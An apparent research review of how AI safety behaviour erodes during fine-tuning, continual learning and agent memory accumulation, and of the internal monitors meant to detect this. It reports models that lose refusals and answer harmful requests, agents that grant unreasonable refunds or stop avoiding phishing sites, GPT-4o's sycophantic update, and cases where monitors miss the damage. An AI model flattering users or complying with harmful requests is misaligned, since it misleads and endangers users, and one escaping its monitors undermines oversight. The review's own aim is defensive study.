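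| Model | Attack success before | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, LoRA | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6%, 55.0% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5%, 52.5% |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1%, 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3%, 69.7% |
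| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0%, 70.9% |
| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7%, 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is much more fragile than general ability. The Qwen results support this well, since attack success rose by 56 to 72 points while MMLU fell by only 3 to 5. The Llama models lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU, a large drop on a test where random guessing scores 25%, so training also damaged their knowledge.

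The method of fine-tuning mattered as much as the data. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did little harm to most of the models with 100 examples, but with 5,000 the attack success rate in the three Llama versions rose to between 31% and 59%. Passing a safety test after a small update is therefore little assurance that a model will pass after a larger one.

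A perfect score before the update was a poor predictor of the score after it. Two Llama versions started at 0%, the best possible score, so the initial test could not distinguish them. After the update, one scored 85.7% and the other 59.6%.

Earlier researchers had blamed conflicting gradients: a few harmless-looking examples might push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. If so, an operator could screen those examples out. Guo and colleagues tested this with two published ways of ranking examples by conflict. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 lowest-ranked examples and on 100 random ones, with these attack success rates:

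| Llama version | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict examples, first ranking | 100 low-conflict examples, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| + 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| + 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Screening reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons and increased it in one. Even in the best case, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests, so an operator who screens the data still has to test the model.

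The lost refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training, without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues take these results, along with measurements inside the model, as evidence that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but that this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. The opening phrase is weaker evidence than the retraining, because a refusal naturally follows an apology whatever the model has recognised. The quick recovery also means that operators may need only a few examples to repair a loss once they have noticed it.

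### Losses that an average hides

A model's average safety score can fall slightly while its caution towards a particular group falls much more. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, defined biased forgetting as one group's loss of accuracy minus the average loss. They trained the base version of LLaMA-2 7B to recognise toxic statements about 13 groups of people, then fine-tuned it on one of three sets of general questions. Adding their biased-forgetting figures to the average losses gives the loss for the worst-affected group.

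| Later training | Average loss of accuracy | Loss for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 6.9 points | 14.3 points |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 4.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Common sense, yes or no | 38.1 points | 48.1 points |

In the first two rows, the worst-affected group lost more than twice the average. Chance exaggerates the gap for the worst of 13 groups, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because statements about Muslims came out worst in all three cases and the groups ranked in a fairly similar order each time.

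The last row has the largest gap but is the hardest to interpret. Accuracy fell to 53%, about what guessing would achieve on two-choice questions. The model may have lost its ability to recognize toxicity, or training on yes-or-no questions may have disrupted how it answered.

When Ung and colleagues taught safety first and general knowledge second, performance on the safety task usually fell more than performance on the general task did in the reverse order. With a test of social bias and the science questions, the bias score fell 43 points when that task came first, compared with 1 point for the science score when the order was reversed. Developers commonly add safety training before customers adapt a model, which is the less favourable order for safety.

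These tasks measured classification, not refusal, but breaking down the results in the same way would suit a hazard test. A warehouse robot might keep slowing for adults on foot but stop slowing for wheelchair users, and a single failure rate covering both groups would not show the difference.

### When repeated tests first showed the loss

Most of these studies tested the model once before fine-tuning and once after. A few tested it repeatedly, which gives some idea of how early a test can detect forgetting.

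| What changed | Testing schedule | When the loss showed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through five specialist fields | After each field | At the first test |
| Weights, through self-generated coding tasks | Every 10 of 200 steps | Gradually throughout |
| Memory of a customer-service agent | Every 10 of 100 rounds | Suddenly, at round 60 |
| Memory of web and household agents | Every 10 or 20 steps | Early, with no recovery |

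The first row comes from an experiment in *SafeAnchor* that trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, with no protection, on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, using 5,000 examples of each. The model's safety score, which combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, started at 91.4 and fell after each field, to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The first drop was about seven times the typical variation between runs, so one test after the medical training would have caught it. The order of the first three fields made little difference, and the score after all three was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

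The protected version lost only about 2 points per field and ended at 81.6. Each drop is small enough to look like noise in a single test, but the total loss of nearly 10 points is clear. A cumulative test such as CUSUM suits this kind of slow decline.

In the second row, Shao and colleagues followed models that improve themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. The models' safety on a standard set of harmful requests declined steadily over 200 steps, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Guo and colleagues' quick repair therefore may not work after every kind of training.

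Another self-training agent in the same study operated a computer. Before the training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. The failure to avoid phishing sites resembles the robot's case more closely than the failure to refuse does, because the user may have asked for something harmless and the danger comes from the environment.

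### Agents whose memory changes while their weights stay fixed

An agent can lose caution without any training. Some agents store notes on past tasks and retrieve the relevant ones for new tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven language models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then tested the agents on harmful ones. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests. For GPT-4o, it rose from 37% to 50% on harmful browser tasks and from 21.2% to 29.0% on dangerous household instructions in a simulator.

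This counts as latent forgetting, but the mechanism is different. The weights never change, so deleting the notes would restore the original agent.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts could explain the effect by removing the notes and lengthening the instructions by the same amount. Attacks on GPT-4o in the browser tasks then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 51% when it used notes it had gathered as it worked. The content of the notes therefore mattered more than their length. The notes mostly described how to complete tasks and gave little guidance on when to stop, and retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe.

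Part of the rise reflects greater skill rather than less caution. Annotators examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to notes that corrected the format of the agent's answer. Without the notes, those agents had failed to produce a usable plan, and the test had counted the failure as safe.

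When agents gathered notes as they worked, the attack success rate rose within the first few tests and never returned to its starting level. In a longer run of over 800 steps, the rate for an agent built on Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 test cases, each measurement had a standard error of about 2 points, so this run is better evidence that the agent did not recover than that it kept getting worse.

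Storing examples of refusal alongside the other notes limited the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, telling their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. The refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%.

Their customer-service agent shows how suddenly memory can change behaviour. Its safety was stable until round 50 and collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to offer refunds too readily. Each test had only ten queries, so it could easily have missed a smaller, earlier change. The agent changed because it was rewarded for handling an encounter badly, not because it had gone a long time without one. Regular testing is useful in both cases, but here the operator could also have found the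 decisive event in the log.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of released systems can also miss a change that none of their tests measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

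OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

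The problem became clear after two days of monitoring the released model. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The case shows the risk of missing tests, but it is not a clear example of latent forgetting. The update added a training signal based on users' approval, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Training may therefore have actively encouraged the behaviour. The problem surfaced within days because occasions for flattery are common in ordinary conversation. A loss that affected only rare and dangerous requests could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

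The user trial failed because it measured approval, and a sycophantic answer may earn more approval than an honest one. This problem extends beyond that trial, and running the trial for longer would not have fixed it. OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and will treat sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release.

### Evaluations that go out of date

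The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current practice relies on freezing a model before evaluating and releasing it. The result then stays valid until the next update. If a model instead learns from its users after release, its weights soon differ from the tested ones, and the evaluation gradually goes out of date.

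The post imagines a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Users sometimes object when it refuses, and many of them have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people, so it refuses less and less, even though no one is attacking it. Some requests may well be harmful, but the assistant gets no signal that a particular answer did harm.

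The obvious response is to test continuously, but the tester would have to keep the tests out of the model's training, as with any held-back hazard test. The post also suggests requiring a new evaluation once a model has drifted past a set limit, and keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned. It acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

The post separates memory from learning in the weights, arguing that an operator can delete a harmful document. That is a fair point about repair, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluation can go out of date even while the weights stay frozen, if the agent has started to collect notes. A large addition to such an agent's memory is as good a reason to retest it as a new version of the model.

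According to the Oxford post of January 2026, continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models, so the post's argument was a forecast. Direct observations of released systems remain scarce. In the studies by Alssum and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, and in *SafeAnchor*, the researchers themselves fine-tuned models with two to eight billion weights. Zhao and colleagues included commercial models but attached their own memory systems to them. The account of the sycophancy episode comes from OpenAI itself and includes no sycophancy scores from before or after the update. No published study appears to have repeatedly given a released system the same hazard test while the system learned from its users.

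Outsiders could do part of this work by sending a fixed set of held-back requests to a public system every week. Their results would reflect both the model and the provider's filters, and the model might answer more cautiously than usual if it detected a test. They would also struggle to link a change to its cause because, according to the Oxford post, providers reveal little about when they update their models. Unless the provider keeps the old version available, only its own staff can run the same requests on both versions.

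## Signals inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can examine its internals as well as test its behaviour. An internal measurement is most useful if it changes before the behaviour does, because the operator can then stop training while the agent is still safe. The lead time is the number of training steps between the internal alarm and the first behavioural test that detects the forgetting. A measurement with no lead time can still be useful if it takes fewer resources than a full hazard test.

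Saunders and colleagues recorded action probabilities in Pong, an internal signal only one step removed from the action. Four other measurements are further removed: the agent's estimate of future cost, the internal patterns that lead a model to refuse, changes in the weights, and the speed at which lost behaviour returns.

### Cost estimates at stored hazard states

Many safe reinforcement-learning agents contain a cost critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow an action in a given state. Training uses these estimates to discourage dangerous actions. An operator can monitor the critic as follows:

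1. At the end of task A, save the robot's inputs from its encounters with people.
2. For each input, record the critic's cost estimates for driving on and for slowing down.
3. Feed the same inputs to the critic at later checkpoints.
4. Track the gap between the two estimates. If it shrinks, the critic is losing the distinction between the dangerous action and the safe one.

Some critics take only the state as input. The operator can then compare the estimates for hazard states with those for ordinary states.

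The critic and the policy can forget at different rates. Suppose a simple critic estimates the cost of driving on as v·x, with the same inputs as the one-neuron robot and weights v = (0.2, 0.7). The estimate is 0.9 with a person in the aisle and 0.2 without. Tasks B, C and D teach the critic that driving on in an empty aisle has zero cost, so its first weight falls to 0 and the estimate for a person settles at 0.7. Over the same period, the policy's chance of slowing for a person falls from 0.98 to 0.27, so it usually drives on even though the critic still assigns that action a high cost.

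A steady estimate is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a collapsed one matters because training will be slow to discourage the dangerous action when people return. The critic is more informative about the policy if the two networks share layers. To measure the lead time, an operator could train a spare robot with no people present and record both the critic's gap and the robot's chance of slowing at each checkpoint.

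### Directions that carry refusal

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Researchers look for directions in these lists that correspond to a behaviour such as refusal. A common method is to average the hidden states for prompts that evoke the behaviour, do the same for prompts that evoke its opposite, and subtract one average from the other. They can then feed a fixed set of prompts to each checkpoint and measure how much of the hidden state still lies along the original direction.

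Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, used several directions together to represent refusal. They tracked three internal quantities:

- **Alignment** is the share of the hidden state's length that lies within the original refusal directions when the model reads a harmful request.
- **Drift** measures how far the refusal directions themselves have turned. It is zero if directions extracted afresh from the new checkpoint span the same space as the old ones.
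- **Interference** is the share of the change caused by training that falls within the original refusal directions.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, with these results:

| Checkpoint | Alignment | Drift | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
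| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

By checkpoint 100, both the internal measures and the attack success rate had changed, so the table doesn't show the internal measures changing first. They could have done so by less than the gap between checkpoints. Alignment had gone through half of its total fall by about checkpoint 270, while attack success didn't reach half of its total rise until about checkpoint 440. But an operator couldn't identify these halfway points during training, because the final values wouldn't be known yet.

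The internal measures might still show early forgetting more clearly. With 100 test prompts, a rise in attack success from 7% to 11% is hard to tell from chance, because the standard error is about 3 points. A fall in alignment from 0.91 to 0.85 could be clearer if alignment varies little between runs, but Asif and Amiri don't report how much it varies.

They also trained a version with a penalty on changes along the refusal directions. Its attack success rate ended at 12% and its alignment at 0.84, which suggests that damage to these directions contributes to the loss of refusal.

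The checkpoint record above comes from a run on harmful examples, which teach a model directly to comply, so this run differs from latent forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data (mathematics, medical questions or general instructions) also damaged the same model, leaving it with an attack success rate between 33% and 40%.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on harmless mathematics and coding data. They compared changes in the models' internal directions for seven concepts, including refusal, with changes in behaviour, and found a correlation as strong as 0.95. Large internal changes went with large behavioural ones, but the correlation doesn't show which came first.

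*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned the directions related to harmfulness by 54.4 degrees on average. Across five models, the probability of starting an answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The paper compares models before and after training, so it also leaves open which change came first.

### A measured lead time

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured lead time directly. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their method had four steps:

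1. Extract directions from the original model for seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.
2. Every 10 training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average hidden state has moved along each direction.
3. Use runs on four datasets to teach a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven movements.
4. Apply it to runs on new datasets and raise an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

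The test covered four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms at 251 safe ones. When seven random directions replaced the trait directions, the monitor missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

In 24 runs, the model's actual share of misaligned answers passed 6%. The monitor's alarm came before that in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a low-overhead way to decide when to run a behavioural test.

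The monitor's design partly explains why it gave no earlier warning than the behavioural test. It estimates the current share of misaligned answers and uses the same 6% threshold as the test, so even a perfect monitor would raise the alarm at the same time. An alarm at a predicted 3% would come sooner, but probably with more false alarms. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so the internal state may contain some early information that is lost with a 6% threshold.

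*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports a different kind of early signal. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many separate features. One feature responds to text by morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made GPT-4o behave badly. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied the proportion of bad ones. The feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, but the copies showed no misalignment in the behavioural test until the proportion reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A signal that appears at a lower proportion of bad data would help an operator choose between datasets, but it doesn't give advance warning in training steps.

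### Scoring a change in the weights

The length of a weight change is a poor guide to its danger, since some weights barely affect behaviour around the hazard. A better score weights each change by its estimated effect there. Let δ be the list of changes in the weights since the old checkpoint. The Fisher information F is a grid of numbers that measures how strongly the model's action probabilities respond to small changes in each weight and each pair of weights. The score is

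½ δᵀFδ

An operator would calculate it as follows:

1. Feed stored hazard states to the old checkpoint and sample actions from its probabilities.
2. For each action, compute the gradient of the logarithm of its probability.
3. Multiply every pair of entries in that gradient and average the products over all the samples. This gives F.
4. At a later checkpoint, subtract the old weights from the new ones to get δ, then apply the formula.

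The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities at the hazard states. The divergence is never negative and is zero when the weights haven't changed, so its slope there is zero. The leading term is therefore quadratic in δ, and its coefficients come from F. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula with an error that grows as the cube of the size of δ. The derivation assumes that the old model already behaves ideally, since otherwise a change in behaviour could be an improvement.

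The warehouse robot has two weights, so F is a two-by-two matrix. At the end of task A, the weights are (2,2) and the robot slows for a person with probability 0.982. The input with a person is (1,1), so all four entries of F equal 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0177. For a change δ = (a,b), the formula reduces to 0.0088 × (a + b)².

| New weights | Change δ | Length of δ | Score | True divergence | Chance of slowing for a person |
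|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 0.97 |
| (−3, 2) | (−5, 0) | 5 | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| (−3, 7) | (−5, 5) | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The longest change is harmless because its two parts cancel out when a person is present, and the score reflects this. EWC's simplified version of the score keeps only the entries of F for single weights and ignores those for pairs, so it would score the harmless change at 0.44, twice as high as the dangerous one.

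The second row shows the formula's main limitation. The formula is fairly accurate for a small change, but it gives less than a fifth of the true divergence for the change that destroys the robot's caution. An operator who relied on the formula alone would badly underestimate the damage.

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, turn the formula into a bound on safe updates. The operator chooses a tolerance ε and allows only changes with ½δᵀFδ ≤ ε. These changes form an ellipsoid that is narrowest in the directions that most affect safe behaviour. In tests with LLaMA-3-8B on 30 tasks, predicted and actual degradation agreed with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is perfect. That figure measures how well the formula predicts the amount of damage, not how early it gives warning.

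Batra and colleagues also derive a quadratic law for successive updates. If ten updates each change the weights by the same δ, the total change is 10δ and the score is 100 times that of a single update. An operator who checks each update separately could approve all ten and still leave the model far outside the bound, so the operator has to measure the total change from the original safe checkpoint.

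For a model with 8 billion weights, F would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Springer and colleagues handled each block of weights separately and compressed it to 4,096 dimensions. They then scored models they had finished training on seven datasets. The score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones when they trained all the weights, but it showed no clear relation to harm when they used LoRA.

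Even when all the weights were trained, the score missed some damage. Training Llama-3.2-3B on 100 selected Alpaca examples raised the harmfulness of its answers from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but the score for this set did not stand out from those of the benign sets. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 100 mathematics problems raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 for bad medical advice. Springer and colleagues still counted the mathematics set as benign, and they report much lower scores for the benign group.

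### Why a decline can look sudden

An agent can pass its hazard tests for a long time and then fail quickly, even if its weights change at a steady pace. Springer and colleagues offer an explanation based on the curvature of the training objective. They start from evidence that safe behaviour depends on a small number of sensitive directions among billions. A random change would almost entirely miss them, and the first updates on an unrelated task may miss them too. But the gradient turns as the weights move. After training for a time t, the change in the weights is approximately

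−t × (initial gradient) + ½t² × (rate at which the gradient turns)

If the initial gradient has no component along the sensitive directions, movement along them comes from the second term and grows as t². The damage is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

Suppose this pattern holds for 1,000 steps. The damage is 0.4% of its final value at step 250 and only 6% at step 500, when movement along the sensitive directions has already reached 25% of its final value. An alarm set at 10% of the final movement would sound at step 316. The damage would not reach 10% of its final value until step 562, so in this ideal case the alarm would sound nearly 250 steps earlier.

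Springer and colleagues propose monitoring this movement during training. Their experiments tested the low-dimensional structure of F and the score on finished models, but not how damage grows over time or how much warning the movement gives. The t⁴ law applies only early in training. In the one-neuron robot, the first update already affects the response to people, so the damage initially grows as t². The robot's chance of slowing still falls late, because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the robot is very cautious.

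Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that early in training on harmless data, a model's weights moved a long way but its safety declined only moderately. They first trained a copy of each model on harmful data and used the difference between its weights and the original ones as a danger direction. They then trained the original Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. As the movement rose from 0 to 6.0, the model's safety score fell from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score then fell to below 1.0, even though the movement was slowing.

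Much of the change in the internal signal came before the collapse, but safety was already declining by then, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not report how many steps before the collapse the signal changed. Llama-2-7B-Chat also declined in two stages, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly on one of the two datasets.

They also used these directions to score individual training examples before training began. For each example, they calculated the weight change that one training step would cause, then subtracted its movement in a safe direction from its movement in the danger direction. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 examples, ordered from highest to lowest risk. The attack success rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 settings.

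The scores also transferred to larger models. When a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on examples scored with the 8-billion-parameter model, attack success ranged from 29% for the riskiest group of examples to 2% for the safest. An operator can therefore use the scores to identify risky data before the first update, but they only predict the data's effect, so the operator would still have to test the trained model.

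### How quickly lost behaviour returns

A failed hazard test doesn't reveal whether an agent has lost the knowledge behind its caution or has only stopped expressing it. Brief retraining can help separate the two:

1. Copy the current model, so that the experiment doesn't alter the working agent.
2. Train the copy on a few hazard examples and test it on different ones after every few updates.
3. Repeat this with a comparison model that never learned the caution but has had the same later training.
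4. Compare how much training each needs to reach the same score.

If the copy recovers much faster than the comparison model, some of the old knowledge has survived. Without that comparison, a quick recovery might mean only that the behaviour is easy to learn.

The choice of target score also matters, because an operator who looks only at full recovery can miss surviving knowledge. After task D, the one-neuron robot has weights (−3,2), and a robot that never learned about people might have (−3,0). If both train only on encounters, in small steps, the second robot needs 2.4 times as much training as the first to reach a 50% chance of slowing. But the first needs only 4% less training than the second to reach the original 98%, because both improve slowly near the top.

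Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, which suggests that the model could still refuse but had stopped doing so. In OpenAI's study of persona features, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found similarly fast recovery when they took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps, so a quick recovery on one test can hide damage elsewhere.

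*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a weaker hint in the same direction. It trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The gradients were smaller during the safe phase, which might mean that safe behaviour was easier to restore, or just that the safe answers were easier to predict.

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a way to detect spurious, or reversible, forgetting during training. The method labels forgetting as spurious if the model's hidden states have changed little but its score on the first word or word fragment of its answer has dropped below a threshold. Wang reports that the method identifies spurious forgetting with 86.2% to 90.6% accuracy and that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse it.

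This result is worth following up, but it isn't evidence about safety, because the measurements Wang describes come from tasks such as sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how far in advance the method warns of forgetting. A proper test would apply the method to refusal and record its alarms alongside the results of a hazard test at every checkpoint.

Relearning speed can't give advance warning, because it can only be measured after the model has forgotten something. An operator might get advance warning by training a copy of each checkpoint on the same small set of harmful examples and measuring how quickly it loses its caution. Asif and Amiri's experiment suggests that ten examples could be enough, but it doesn't show whether a model's caution becomes easier to remove before its ordinary test scores fall.

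### False alarms and missed losses

A model's internal state can move a long way without any harm. Nghiem and colleagues trained models to answer the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or sensible advice. The sensible advice moved Llama's internal state 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, and Qwen's 65% as far. Yet at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after training on sensible advice, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on dangerous advice. An alarm based on distance alone could easily have stopped the harmless runs. Using the pattern across all seven directions worked much better, with false alarms at 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

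Distance can also keep growing while behaviour improves. Elcock and colleagues found that some behaviours, such as sycophancy, worsened early in training and then partly recovered, while the hidden states kept moving away from their starting point. Behaviour had improved through internal changes that did not restore the original state, so a monitor that treated that state as the only safe one would have reported continuing decline.

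A monitor can miss harm when conditions differ from those used to calibrate it. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated theirs on runs that used LoRA. When they trained all the weights instead, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before it was recalibrated and 16.4% afterward. It also failed on models that were misaligned from the start, and recalibration did not make it reliable on them. Dependence on calibration conditions is a particular problem for agents that keep learning, because each new task begins from a different internal state.

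An agent can become less cautious because of notes in its memory, without any change to its weights. In that case, the Fisher score stays at exactly zero.

Most of this evidence concerns refusal or emergent misalignment in language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. GPT-4o is an exception, but the experiments on it used deliberately bad training data. A robot's policy may have no direction that corresponds to slowing down for people, so its designers would have to establish that one exists before monitoring it.
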